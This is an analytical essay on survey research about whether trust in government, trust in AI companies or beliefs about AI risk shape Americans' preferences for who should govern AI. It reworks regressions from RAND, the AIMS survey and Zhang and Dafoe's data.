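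The wording of the survey questions may explain part of the asymmetry. The question about competition doesn't mention the government, so there is little reason for trust in the government to affect the answers. None of the three questions has people choose who should write the rules for a particular industry. In *Fear, Trust and Demand for Regulation*, Borisova, Frye and colleagues (2022) argue that such questions are too abstract and may measure general attitudes toward the state. They asked more than 23,000 Russians about specific Covid-19 rules, such as mask mandates and lockdowns, and found that people with more trust in institutions wanted more regulation. Trust in the government may matter more when people have a specific rule and enforcer in mind.

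### What the view predicts for AI

Both versions imply that, among people who see the same risk in AI, those who trust companies more will support state-led governance less. The symmetric version also implies that those who trust the government more will support it more, by about the same amount. In an American survey about AI, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more also supported regulation more, which counts against the asymmetric version. But the link between trust in companies and support for stronger regulation disappeared once they controlled for perceived risk.

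The versions differ most over people like Lena, who are common. If everyone in the USC survey on data centers answered both questions about trust, at least 30% had no trust at all in either big tech or the national government. Under the symmetric version, these people would be lukewarm about a federal AI agency, and if trust in both institutions fell equally, support for the agency would not change. Under the asymmetric version, they would want the agency as much as Maria does, and the same fall in trust would increase support for it. The asymmetric version might also explain why at least 19% of Verasight's respondents apparently wanted the government to have the final say on AI safety but didn't trust it more than Anthropic to judge a model.

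Czeglédi's results suggest that distrust of companies should be more strongly linked to preferences about AI in the United States than in most other places, because the United States has the highest individualism score in that data. Studies of Americans may therefore overstate how much this distrust matters elsewhere.

An experiment could test the view more directly by describing the same rule to everyone and varying only who enforces it. Maria should favor the rule more when a federal agency enforces it, and Tom when an industry body does. If they reacted alike, relative trust would have little to do with their preferences. The view would also be doubtful if trust stopped predicting preferences among people with the same beliefs about AI's risks, or if people who could evaluate AI models themselves relied on trust as much as everyone else, since the view assumes that people rely on trust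 because they can't check for themselves.

Relative trust could also matter only for some people. Borisova and colleagues found that trust in institutions was related to demand for Covid-19 regulation among Russians who weren't very afraid of catching the virus. Those who were afraid enough wanted strict rules even if they distrusted the government that would enforce them. If fear of AI works the same way, Tom might prefer company-led governance if he thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and demand a federal license if he thinks it is 60%, with no change in whom he trusts.

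## The view that beliefs about risk decide

Tom thinks a federal AI agency would prevent only one AI disaster in ten. He also thinks its delays and favoritism would do 3 units of harm, while a disaster would do 100. If he puts the chance of a disaster under company rules at 20%, he expects the agency to prevent 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units of harm on average, which is less than the harm it would do, so he opposes it. If he puts the chance at 60%, he expects it to prevent 6 units and wants it, though his opinion of the government is the same. Maria expects the agency to prevent half of all disasters and do the same 3 units of harm, so she wants it in both cases and disagrees with Tom only when the risk is 20%.

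On this view, people who think AI is dangerous want it strictly controlled by whoever can do so, and usually only a government can stop a company that doesn't want to stop. If most people are frightened enough, differences in trust will hardly affect whether they want a regulator. The Russians who feared Covid-19 fit this pattern. So do the results of *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which high perceived risk predicted support for regulating AI but trust in firms or government did not.

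The view can also explain surveys in which trust does predict preferences. People who trust AI companies may believe the companies' claims that their products are safe, so they see less danger and want less control over AI. A researcher who measured only trust would mistake the effect of seeing less danger for an effect of trust.

People can also fear a technology without distrusting the institutions behind it. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) discusses research on a Swedish referendum about a nuclear waste site, which suggested that people may trust the experts in charge and still reject such a site. One explanation is that they doubt the science is advanced enough to identify all the dangers. Similarly, scientists are among the groups Americans trust most, but in a survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, only 19% of Americans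 thought scientists understood the health effects of genetically modified food very well. Someone could likewise trust an AI company's intentions but think that nobody, including its engineers, understands what it is building.

Trust may matter only because it changes how much danger people see. Psychologists have studied the link between trust and perceived danger mostly with GM food and nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. They usually measured whether people accept a technology, not who they think should control it.

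### Trust lowers perceived danger

The trust-first account looks like this when applied to AI:

trust in AI companies → less perceived danger → less support for strict control

Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested a model of this kind for gene technology on 1,001 Swiss citizens aged 18 to 74. In the model, people who trust the institutions that use gene technology see more benefit and less risk in it, and those two judgments determine whether they accept it, with no direct effect of trust on acceptance. Siegrist used structural equation modeling, in which the researcher specifies which variables affect which others and then checks whether the correlations this implies match the data. The model fit the data very well for both women and men.

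A good match between a causal model and the data doesn't show that the model has the direction of causation right. Suppose trust has a correlation of 0.5 with seeing a technology as safe, which in turn has a correlation of 0.5 with accepting it. A causal chain from trust to perceived safety to acceptance implies a correlation of 0.25 between trust and acceptance, and so does the reverse chain.

The differences between the sexes also show that trust alone doesn't explain acceptance. Women had more trust than men but saw less benefit in gene technology and accepted it less.

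Hu and colleagues extended Siegrist's model with face-to-face interviews of 1,091 Chinese adults in 2019. They separated trust in industry from trust in public organizations, such as regulators and public research institutes. People who trusted industry more saw less risk in GM food, while people who trusted public organizations more saw more benefit. There was no significant direct link between trust in industry and perceived benefit, or between trust in public organizations and perceived risk. If AI is similar, beliefs about risk should explain more of the effect of trust in companies than of the effect of trust in government. That would fit Bullock and colleagues' survey, where trust in AI companies no longer mattered after they controlled for perceived risk.

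Surveys on nanotechnology also linked trust to perceived risk. In studies that Zhang and Dafoe review, Americans with less confidence in the industry's business leaders thought nanotechnology was riskier, as did people who doubted that government agencies would protect them. For *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts about 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other hazards, including asbestos. The perceived risk of an application was related both to how much people dreaded it and to how much they trusted government agencies. But this result comes from aggregated data, so it doesn't show that individuals with more trust saw less risk.

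A meta-analysis of 11 surveys on nanotechnology found that the public expected more benefit than risk, but a large share was unsure. People without a firm opinion of a technology can't easily base their trust in its makers on that opinion, which makes it more plausible that trust came first. But they might have judged both the technology and its makers by their feelings about new technology in general.

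An influential finding from 2000 was that people rely on trust to judge a danger when they know little about it. *Is the effect of trust on risk perceptions a matter of knowledge* (2024) reports a replication attempt whose results contradicted this. Further analyses that the researchers had not planned suggested that people depend on powerful others when they have too little personal control over a threat. If so, even people who know a lot about AI may rely on trust, since hardly any of them can control what the companies build.

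### Liking or disliking the technology produces both

Eiser, Miles and Frewer drew attention in 2002 to the possibility that attitudes come before trust. A person who dislikes AI may conclude both that it is dangerous and that the people who make it are untrustworthy. The attitude-first account has three arrows from the same starting point:

liking AI → more trust in the institutions behind it
liking AI → less perceived danger
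liking AI → less support for strict control

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared this account with the trust-first one using three datasets on British attitudes to GM food. They concluded that people's trust in regulation reflected how acceptable they found GM food, rather than determining it. People's general good or bad feeling about GM food explained much of the association between their trust, their judgments of risk and benefit, and their acceptance.

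An experiment on GM food, reported in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), supports the same conclusion. People's attitudes to the food appeared to determine how much they trusted sources of information about it, and their trust in a source did not appear to change how they reacted to the information.

But as Eiser (2004) points out in *Public Perception of Risk*, trusting someone to inform you about a risk is different from trusting them to control it. Tom might ignore everything a company says about the safety of its model and still think that its engineers would manage the model better than federal officials would. The experiment was about trust in sources of information. Choosing between regulators depends mainly on trusting them to control the risk, so Poortinga and Pidgeon's result, which concerns trust in regulation, is more relevant here.

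Trust also responds to what institutions do. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes an experiment in which Slovic and colleagues showed people 45 statements of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear power plant, for example about its record keeping. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. If trust were only a sign of how people feel about nuclear power, news about record keeping should hardly have affected it. But Eiser and White add that people more readily trust news that fits their existing attitudes.

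Trust and beliefs about risk may well influence each other. Eiser describes a loop in which we accept the opinions of people we like and also like people more if they share our opinions. Tom might think AI is safe, warm to an executive who agrees with him, and then become surer that AI is safe because the executive said so. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) allowed for this problem in their analysis of a 2005 European survey on GM organisms, reasoning that people may form their trust, risk beliefs and acceptance at the same time.

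### Trust and risk beliefs act separately

The separate-effects account has no arrow between trust and perceived danger:

trust in AI companies → less support for strict control
perceived danger → more support for strict control

*The Effect of Trust on Public Support for Biotechnology* (James, 2002) offers some evidence that trust has an effect of its own. It used telephone interviews with 1,067 Americans in 1997 and 1998. James counted people as supporters of a use of biotechnology if they thought it was useful, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and as trusting if they had at least some confidence in both university scientists and food manufacturers.

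An ordinary regression treats trust as given. James argued that this gives the wrong answer because people decide whether to trust by weighing what they could gain and lose. James therefore predicted each person's trust from other information about them, then used the predicted trust instead of the reported trust to explain support. The estimated effect of trust became more than four times as large, and exceeded that of perceived risk.

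That is hard to reconcile with Siegrist's model, in which trust affects acceptance only through perceived risk and benefit. But James's correction works only if whatever predicts trust has no other effect on support. This is a strong assumption because, in the theory behind the correction, trust depends on expected gains and losses, which could easily affect support directly.

The account is probably too simple in any case. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* argues that risk perception, trust and fairness interact, so researchers shouldn't treat them as independent predictors. Tom, for example, multiplies the chance of a disaster by the share of disasters he trusts the agency to prevent, so the effect of each depends on the other.

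None of these studies settles which account is right for AI. *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the research, concludes that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect. AI may also differ from the older technologies. Zhang and Dafoe found that trust didn't predict support for developing AI, which they note is contrary to the earlier research.

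### What happens when researchers hold risk beliefs constant

A regression can show whether trust predicts preferences among people who see the same risk, but whether the result measures the *effect* of trust depends on which account is correct.

If trust shapes beliefs about risk, holding those beliefs constant hides part of trust's effect. Suppose one more unit of trust in companies lowers a person's estimate of the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, and each percentage point in that estimate adds 0.05 to their support for government control on the 0-to-10 scale. Trust then lowers support by 0.5 through risk beliefs. If it also lowers support by 0.3 directly, its full effect is −0.8, but a regression that holds risk beliefs constant gives −0.3. If trust has no direct effect, the regression gives zero, even though a scandal that lowered trust in companies by one unit would raise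 support for government control by 0.5.

Adjusting for perceived risk could also distort the comparison between trust in companies and trust in government. If the Chinese results on GM food carry over to AI, the adjustment removes much of the effect of trust in companies but leaves the effect that trust in government has through perceived benefits. Trust in government would then look more important partly because the researcher controlled for risk and not for benefit.

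If attitudes come first, the opposite problem arises, because trust can seem to matter when it has no effect. Suppose liking AI correlates at 0.6 with trust in companies, −0.6 with perceived danger and −0.5 with wanting government control, and nothing else connects these three. Trust then correlates at −0.3 with wanting government control. Holding perceived danger constant reduces this only to a standardized coefficient of −0.22, because perceived danger is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes AI.

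Perceived danger has a coefficient of +0.22 in the same regression, which is just as misleading. The attitude-first account therefore doesn't support the view that beliefs about risk decide how people want AI to be governed. If the account is right, trust and risk beliefs both result from how people feel about AI, and neither decides what governance they want.

The adjusted coefficient is the right measure of the effect of trust only if trust and risk beliefs act separately and the survey measures risk beliefs well. If trust and perceived danger are unrelated, as the separate-effects account holds, adding perceived danger to the regression should barely change the coefficient for trust. The result for trust in AI companies in Bullock and colleagues' survey counts against this prediction.

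### Danger doesn't settle who should be in charge

Supporters of the relative-trust view can accept that fear makes people want more control and still object that fear doesn't determine whom they want to exercise that control. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% thought AI or robots should be carefully managed. In another survey they cite, half of Americans didn't know or wouldn't say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed.

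Tom's calculation changes if he has a second option. Suppose the industry proposes its own inspection body with the power to block releases, and Tom expects it to prevent four disasters in ten, with the same downside of 3 units as the federal agency. If he puts the chance of disaster at 20%, the industry body's advantage over the agency is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1) × 100 = 6 units. At 60%, it is 18 units. When he thinks disaster is more likely, he wants control more, but he also has a stronger reason to want it from the side he trusts. Relative trust therefore matters more to him at 60% than at 20%, the reverse of what happened when the federal agency was the only regulator on offer.

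A defender of the risk view could reply that few people are like this Tom. Someone who expects a 60% chance of disaster under company rules is unlikely to think highly of the companies, and may see them as the source of the danger. But a person like Tom could trust the leading American companies and still fear criminals, or reckless competitors that an industry body could rein in. If such people are rare, a regression's predictions for them are based mostly on data from people with more common combinations of trust and fear.

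The two sides therefore disagree most clearly about people who fear AI and trust companies more than the government. If beliefs about risk decide people's preferences, this group should choose a government regulator even over a strong industry body. Surveys that ask only whether AI needs regulation can't test this. The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* offered a choice between government and private authority. People who saw more risk in AI favored safety over innovation more strongly, but the paper reports no similar shift toward government.

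## The view that people who distrust both want independent or shared control

Lena trusts neither the government nor AI companies, so a choice between them doesn't help her. She might prefer a body independent of both, such as a board of scientists. Or she might accept shared control by the government and the companies, provided each can stop the other.

Lena may have good reasons for distrusting both. A company profits from releasing a model early, and a government may want to use the model to watch its own citizens. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons,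 while 29% would make them give the military full access. Only 14% named AI companies as the institution they trusted most on AI decisions, so at least 39% would let companies restrain the government even though they don't trust companies most. But in Verasight's poll, 49% gave the government the last word in a safety dispute with the companies. The polls had different respondents, but they suggest that many Americans want each side to restrain the other.

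### When two distrusted institutions are better than one

Suppose Lena thinks the government would wrongly approve a dangerous model half the time, and that companies would too. If the model needs approval from both, and their mistakes are unrelated, it would be released 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, compared with 50% if only one of them decided.

Maria expects the government to fail 10% of the time and the companies 50%. Requiring both to approve would lower the failure rate to 5%, only five points better than the government alone. If joint approval also delays useful models, Lena may think the delay is worthwhile and Maria may not.

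But sharing control helps less if Lena's distrust is extreme. If she expects each side to fail 90% of the time, both will fail 81% of the time. Requiring a second approval then lowers her risk by only nine percentage points, so she needs a third party. Shared control is most attractive to people who think each institution is about as likely to fail as not.

The calculation also assumes that governments and companies fail for different reasons. Some British people doubt this. *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey and focus groups by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, describes a widespread fear that the technology industry has too much influence over political leaders. A civil servant who took part complained that current and former staff of the leading AI labs fill the government's advisory bodies. If the same lobbyists sway both governments and companies, joint approval adds little,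 and the case for an independent body is stronger.

### The RAND survey

Sargent and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, came closest to offering people like Lena the option of shared control. In March and April 2025, they surveyed 2,000 US adults through RAND's American Life Panel and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education and income.

They first asked how important it was for "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" to oversee the most capable AI systems, those that rival or exceed human abilities. About 78% rated this at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10.

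Then they asked whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents picked either "none of the above" or one of the six options described earlier, which include a public-private partnership and a multinational one. The answers appeared in random order.

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Its share must have been at least about a fifth. The partnerships together received more than half of the remaining answers, which would have been impossible if "None of the above", and therefore each partnership, had received less than that. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

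The result is striking because the same people cared a lot about national competition. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

### How the regression works

The regression described earlier predicts a number, but these answers are categories. Sargent and colleagues therefore used a multinomial logit, which compares every answer with one reference answer, here "none of the above". For each of the other six answers it estimates a separate equation:

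ln(probability of the answer / probability of "none of the above") = a + b1 × importance of monitoring + b2 × importance of US leadership + b3 × concern about Chinese leadership + terms for age, income and sex

The ratio inside the logarithm is the odds of giving that answer rather than "none of the above". One more point on a rating adds its coefficient *b* to the logarithm, and so multiplies the odds by exp(*b*). These are the coefficients per point, with an asterisk where the link is unlikely to be due to chance:

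| Answer | Importance of monitoring | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.208* | 0.162* | −0.046 |
| Public-private partnership | 0.023 | 0.250* | 0.044 |
| US government | 0.111* | 0.231* | 0.135* |
| Private firms | −0.097* | 0.172* | 0.108* |
| Foreign government | −0.369* | 0.242* | 0.113 |
| No oversight necessary | −0.314* | 0.267* | 0.000 |

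Two answers can be compared directly by subtracting one coefficient from the other, because the reference answer cancels out. For multinational partnerships and private firms, the difference is 0.208 − (−0.097) = 0.305 per point of importance given to monitoring. If one person rates monitoring at 10 and an otherwise similar person rates it at 5, the first person's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over private firms are about 4.6 times as high (exp(5 × 0.305)).

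Odds can make a change look bigger than it is, so it helps to turn them into shares. Imagine 100 people who rate monitoring at 5. Thirty answer "none of the above", 20 choose each kind of partnership, and 15 each choose the US government and private firms. Among similar people who rate monitoring at 10, the coefficients imply about 39 for multinational partnerships, 21 for "none of the above", 18 for the US government, 16 for public-private partnerships and 6 for private firms. (The starting shares are invented.)

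The share of people choosing public-private partnerships falls in this example, although the coefficient is slightly positive, because other answers gain faster. This makes it harder to treat support for public-private and multinational partnerships as a single preference for shared control. People who most want oversight lean toward multinational partnerships. Public-private partnerships appeal to a different group. The odds of choosing one over "none of the above" were about 2.6 times as high for men as for women, and nearly three times as high in households with $100,000 or more a year as in those with under $25,000.

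People who are more concerned about China are more likely to support American institutions. A five-point increase in concern is associated with roughly double the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing private firms. The odds of choosing either kind of partnership show no clear change.

### What the survey can't show about distrust

The regression contains no measure of institutional trust. The survey's only question about trust is also its measure of preferred governance, so a person who chose the US government reported trust and preference in a single answer. That answer can't be used to test whether trust predicts preference. Ratings of how important monitoring is can't be used to measure distrust either, because someone could rate it at 10 and trust the government to do it.

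The popularity of public-private partnerships doesn't show that people support them out of distrust either. Omar, who trusts both the government and companies, has an obvious reason to like a partnership between them. Lena, who distrusts both, might see it as the two making deals with each other. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), only 43% were confident that the government and tech companies could work together effectively to regulate AI. Perhaps support for partnerships comes mainly from those people.

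"Manage and operate" is also different from "oversee", since someone could reasonably want private firms to operate the most powerful models and the government to inspect them. Sargent and colleagues chose the phrase "manage and operate" because they thought the public would find it easier than abstract questions about governance, and because some proposals would let only approved organizations run those models.

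"Multinational partnership" is vague too. Sargent and colleagues had in mind arrangements such as an international body that inspects AI training facilities, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear ones, or a jointly funded laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But respondents saw only the label, and some may have thought it meant multinational companies.

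### What "none of the above" means

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion or declining to answer. But Lena could pick it because she distrusts everyone on the list. If most people who picked it are like her, the survey is evidence against shared control, because they turned down both partnerships. We could learn much less from it about independent control, which wasn't on the list.

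Many people probably have no opinion about who should be in charge. In a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 33% weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. Only 1% weren't sure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 42% were unsure who should lead, compared with 28% of heavy users. This looks more like unfamiliarity than distrust, though a person who distrusts both levels of government might also say "not sure".

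When ITIF asked which institution people trusted most, 25% chose "not sure." Some of them would presumably have chosen "none of the above" if ITIF had offered that instead.

RAND's own coefficients also suggest this. People who rated American leadership as more important were more likely to choose every answer over "none of the above", including a foreign government. Wanting America to lead is unlikely to make someone choose a foreign government. A more likely explanation is that people who care about the subject tend both to give high ratings and to have an opinion about who should run AI.

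Carelessness could explain some of the answers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* treated "none of the above" on a different question in its 2018 survey as non-response. It found that this non-response was related to inattention, measured by how long people took to finish the survey.

Other respondents may want nobody to operate these systems, but the question assumes that somebody will. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 US adults said that developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and its wording may have raised the figure, but even if the true figure were half that, many people would have no suitable answer on RAND's list.

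"None of the above" probably covers all of these people, many of whom have no opinion, so the share who chose it is a poor estimate of how many Americans distrust everybody.

### Independent experts cost respondents nothing

Other surveys do include independent experts as an option, and it usually gets strong support, as in Navigator's and Fathom's polls. But "independent experts" are easy to approve of because they have no party or record in office, and pollsters seldom say who would appoint and pay them or what would happen when they disagree.

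More people choose independent experts when they can also choose others. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. These add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one, and at least 20% chose both experts and the government. When ITIF asked which single institution people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board still came first, but with only 22%.

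The two questions also differ in the role they give experts, and Gallup's figure is about testing. When Gallup asked who should write the rules, 54% of respondents chose the government and 53% chose companies working together. People may want independent experts to check AI models without wanting them to govern the industry. Support for independent testing is compatible with all three views, since Maria and Tom could each want outside inspectors to help the institution they trust.

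When a survey question gives experts a broader role, their lead over the government can be small. The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, and international scientific organizations came first, with national government agencies a very close second.

An expert body with power over companies also needs a government to create it. In *UK Compass*, 80% of British adults distrusted the government's ability to control AI, but 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, so at least 65% held both opinions. One focus-group participant, a policy researcher who distrusted the government, argued that only government can make rules, so people must demand that it become capable of making them.

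A defender of independent control could reply that people want laws creating an independent regulator. That is plausible for Britain. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. In NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely. But Lena would have to trust the government to set up the regulator and then not interfere with it.

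### Comparing people who trust both, one or neither

The direct test is to sort respondents by whether they trust only government, only companies, both or neither, and compare what they choose. No published survey on AI governance seems to do this. Bullock and colleagues measured both kinds of trust, but not who people want in charge. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* splits its respondents by trust in government and, separately, by trust in tech firms, so each low-trust group mixes people who distrust both with people who distrust only one. The same data could separate them, although the experiment didn't include an independent body among its options.

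A better survey would measure trust in each institution first, then ask people to choose among the government, companies, an expert body and joint approval, with separate answers for "not sure" and "nobody should build this". It could also state a drawback of each choice. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey in which Fathom had 2,036 people rate 20 principles for AI and then tested those principles against trade-offs such as higher taxpayer spending. A question about an expert body could mention that voters could not remove its members.

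If the view is right, Lena should choose the expert body or joint approval more often than Maria or Tom, even when she has to give something up for it. The comparison with Omar matters just as much, because if he chooses joint approval as often as Lena does, its popularity can't be due to distrust.

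## Does trust still predict preferences when risk beliefs are held constant?

Two American surveys seem to give opposite answers. Zhang and Dafoe concluded from 2018 data that trust in institutions doesn't predict support for developing AI. Bullock and colleagues found in 2023 data that trust in government and in AI companies both predict support for slowing AI down, even among people who see the same risk. But the 2018 result may contain no information about trust, and the 2023 result depends heavily on how one measures trust in government.

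### The null result from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much they supported or opposed the development of AI and scored the answers from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). They sorted the institutions that respondents had rated into four types: corporate, international, US government and "others", such as universities and nonprofits. They then ran one regression for trust to develop AI and another for trust to manage it, with these coefficients:

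| Type of institution | Trust to develop AI | Trust to manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| International | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| US government | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, so none of these coefficients differs detectably from zero. If the coefficients measure trust, they are precise enough to indicate that one more point of trust in companies, on a scale from 0 to 3, would change support for AI by less than a tenth of a point.

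Even then, it would be little evidence of how people want AI to be governed, because someone who wants AI developed under a strict federal license and someone who wants no rules could give the same answer to Zhang and Dafoe's question. The regressions also leave out risk beliefs. The analysis was exploratory, meaning Zhang and Dafoe hadn't committed to it before they saw the data, though they had for nearly everything else in the article.

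A more serious problem is that the "corporate" variable may record only whether a rating was about a company, not how much the respondent trusted that company. Zhang and Dafoe treat "others" as the reference group, which normally means that the remaining institution types are yes-or-no variables. Each respondent contributed five rows of data, one for each institution they rated, and their support for AI was the same in all five. Because the survey assigned institutions at random, rows about companies and rows about universities should have the same average support for AI, whatever role trust plays.

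The coefficient for "corporate" could be about zero even if trust in companies completely determined support for AI. Suppose everyone who trusts companies scores 2 and everyone who doesn't scores −2. If the two groups are equally large, each supplies about half of the rows about companies and half of the rows about universities. Average support is then about zero in both sets of rows, so the coefficient is about zero too.

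The number of terms in the regressions suggests that they did not include a trust score. Each has 79 degrees of freedom, which here is the number of terms apart from the intercept. *Appendix C* of the 2019 report on the same survey lists 19 demographic variables. Three types of institution, 19 demographic variables and the 57 pairings between them add up to exactly 79, which leaves no term for a trust score. Another regression in the article, which combines 13 problems in AI governance with the same demographics, fits the same pattern, with 12 terms for the problems, 19 for the demographics and 228 for the pairings, or 259 in total.

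The count isn't conclusive, because replacing the three types with three trust scores would also give 79. But a regression on trust scores would have no obvious use for a reference group. The intercept also suggests that the regressions used types. It is 0.26 in both, almost the same as average support for AI in the whole sample (0.25). If the regressions used trust scores, the intercept would usually be the predicted support of people who have no trust.

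The article leaves the question open. Zhang and Dafoe have made the survey data public, according to *Appendix A* of the 2019 report, so another researcher could add the trust scores to the regression. Until someone does, the null result shouldn't count for or against any of the three views.

### The 2023 survey

Bullock and colleagues used a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July 2023. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, race, education, income and region. Bullock and colleagues averaged the answers to related questions into six measures, all running from 1 to 7:

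| Measure | What the questions covered | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Support for slowing AI | Public campaigns to slow AI development; government regulation that slows it (asked once as support, once as opposition) | 4.79 |
| Support for bans | Bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI | 4.71 |
| Trust in government | Trust in governments; whether they can enforce rules on AI development effectively; whether they have the power to regulate it | 4.24 |
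| Trust in AI companies | Trust in companies; whether makers of large language models put safety over profits; whether an AI's creators can control all its present and future versions | 3.34 |
| Trust in AI technologies | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 |
| Risk beliefs | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction; whether it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations | 4.56 |

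They then ran three regressions for each outcome. The first contained only demographic traits, political orientation and how often people came across AI, and explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. The second added the three kinds of trust, and the third added risk beliefs. These are the standardized coefficients:

| Predictor | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
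|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Risk beliefs | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Trust still predicts preferences in these results, but much less well than risk beliefs do. Suppose Maria's trust in government is one standard deviation above average and her trust in companies is one below, Tom is the reverse, and they are otherwise alike. The full model predicts that Maria would score about 0.9 points higher than Tom on support for slowing AI and about 0.2 points higher on support for bans. If two people had identical trust, but one was a standard deviation above average in risk beliefs and the other a standard deviation below, they would differ by 1.5 points on slowing AI and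 1.9 on bans.

For slowing AI, the coefficients for government and company trust fit the symmetric version of the relative-trust view. Under that view, risk beliefs should also be a minor factor, but here they are the strongest predictor. For bans, the coefficient for company trust has the opposite sign from the one the view predicts and is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason risk beliefs predict preferences so well may be the format of the questions. Respondents answered all four risk questions and all three ban questions by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and agreeing always meant seeing more risk or giving more support to a ban. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. The answers about slowing AI show a hint of this tendency. Support for government regulation averaged 4.90 when the statement favored it and the equivalent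 of 4.60 when the statement opposed it. The gap is small, so the tendency probably explains only a little of the difference in how well risk beliefs and trust predict preferences.

### How trust in government changes sign

On its own, the government trust index has almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05), but its coefficient is 0.23 in the regression that leaves out risk beliefs. The simple correlation doesn't separate people's general level of trust from their trust in government relative to companies, so the first masks the second. The regression includes both government and company trust to address this problem.

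Call the preference's correlation with trust in government r1, its correlation with trust in companies r2, and the correlation between the two kinds of trust r12. In a regression with only these two predictors and everything in standard deviations, each correlation is the sum of a direct part and a part that comes through the other kind of trust:

r1 = b1 + b2 × r12

r2 = b2 + b1 × r12

Solving the two equations for the coefficients gives

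b1 = (r1 − r2 × r12) / (1 − r12²)

b2 = (r2 − r1 × r12) / (1 − r12²)

In the AIMS data, support for slowing AI correlates at −0.05 with the government index and −0.41 with company trust, and the two kinds of trust correlate at 0.50. So:

b1 = (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.21

b2 = (−0.41 + 0.05 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51

The positive b1 doesn't survive a change in the measure. Bullock and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the first of the three questions about government, the one that asks directly about trust. That answer correlates at −0.28 with support for slowing AI and at 0.68 with company trust. The formula then gives

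b1 = (−0.28 + 0.41 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0

b2 = (−0.41 + 0.28 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ −0.41

So among people with equal trust in companies, those who say they trust governments more are no more likely to want AI slowed down. Bullock and colleagues nevertheless report a small positive coefficient for the single question, 0.09 before they add risk beliefs and 0.08 after. Nearly all of the difference arises because their regressions also hold trust in AI technologies constant. Adding trust in AI technologies to the calculation raises b1 from zero to 0.11, close to the published figure.

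The results for company trust also differ in these regressions. Its coefficient for bans is −0.07 and not significant, even before risk beliefs are added. With the three-question index, it was −0.11 and significant. That link disappeared when risk beliefs were added, which led Bullock and colleagues to suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly through its effect on perceived risk. For slowing AI, the coefficient stays negative and significant with either measure.

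### Trust, or a belief that government can regulate?

Two of the three questions in the government index are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. On average, respondents rated their trust in governments at 3.09 out of 7 but gave about 4.8 on each question about power, so many people evidently have little trust in governments but think they can control AI.

Direct trust in governments correlates at −0.28 with support for slowing AI, but the index as a whole correlates at only −0.05. The published averages, standard deviations and correlations imply that the other two questions must have a slightly positive correlation with support for slowing AI, about 0.06 on average. The belief that government *can* regulate therefore accounts for much of the index's positive coefficient.

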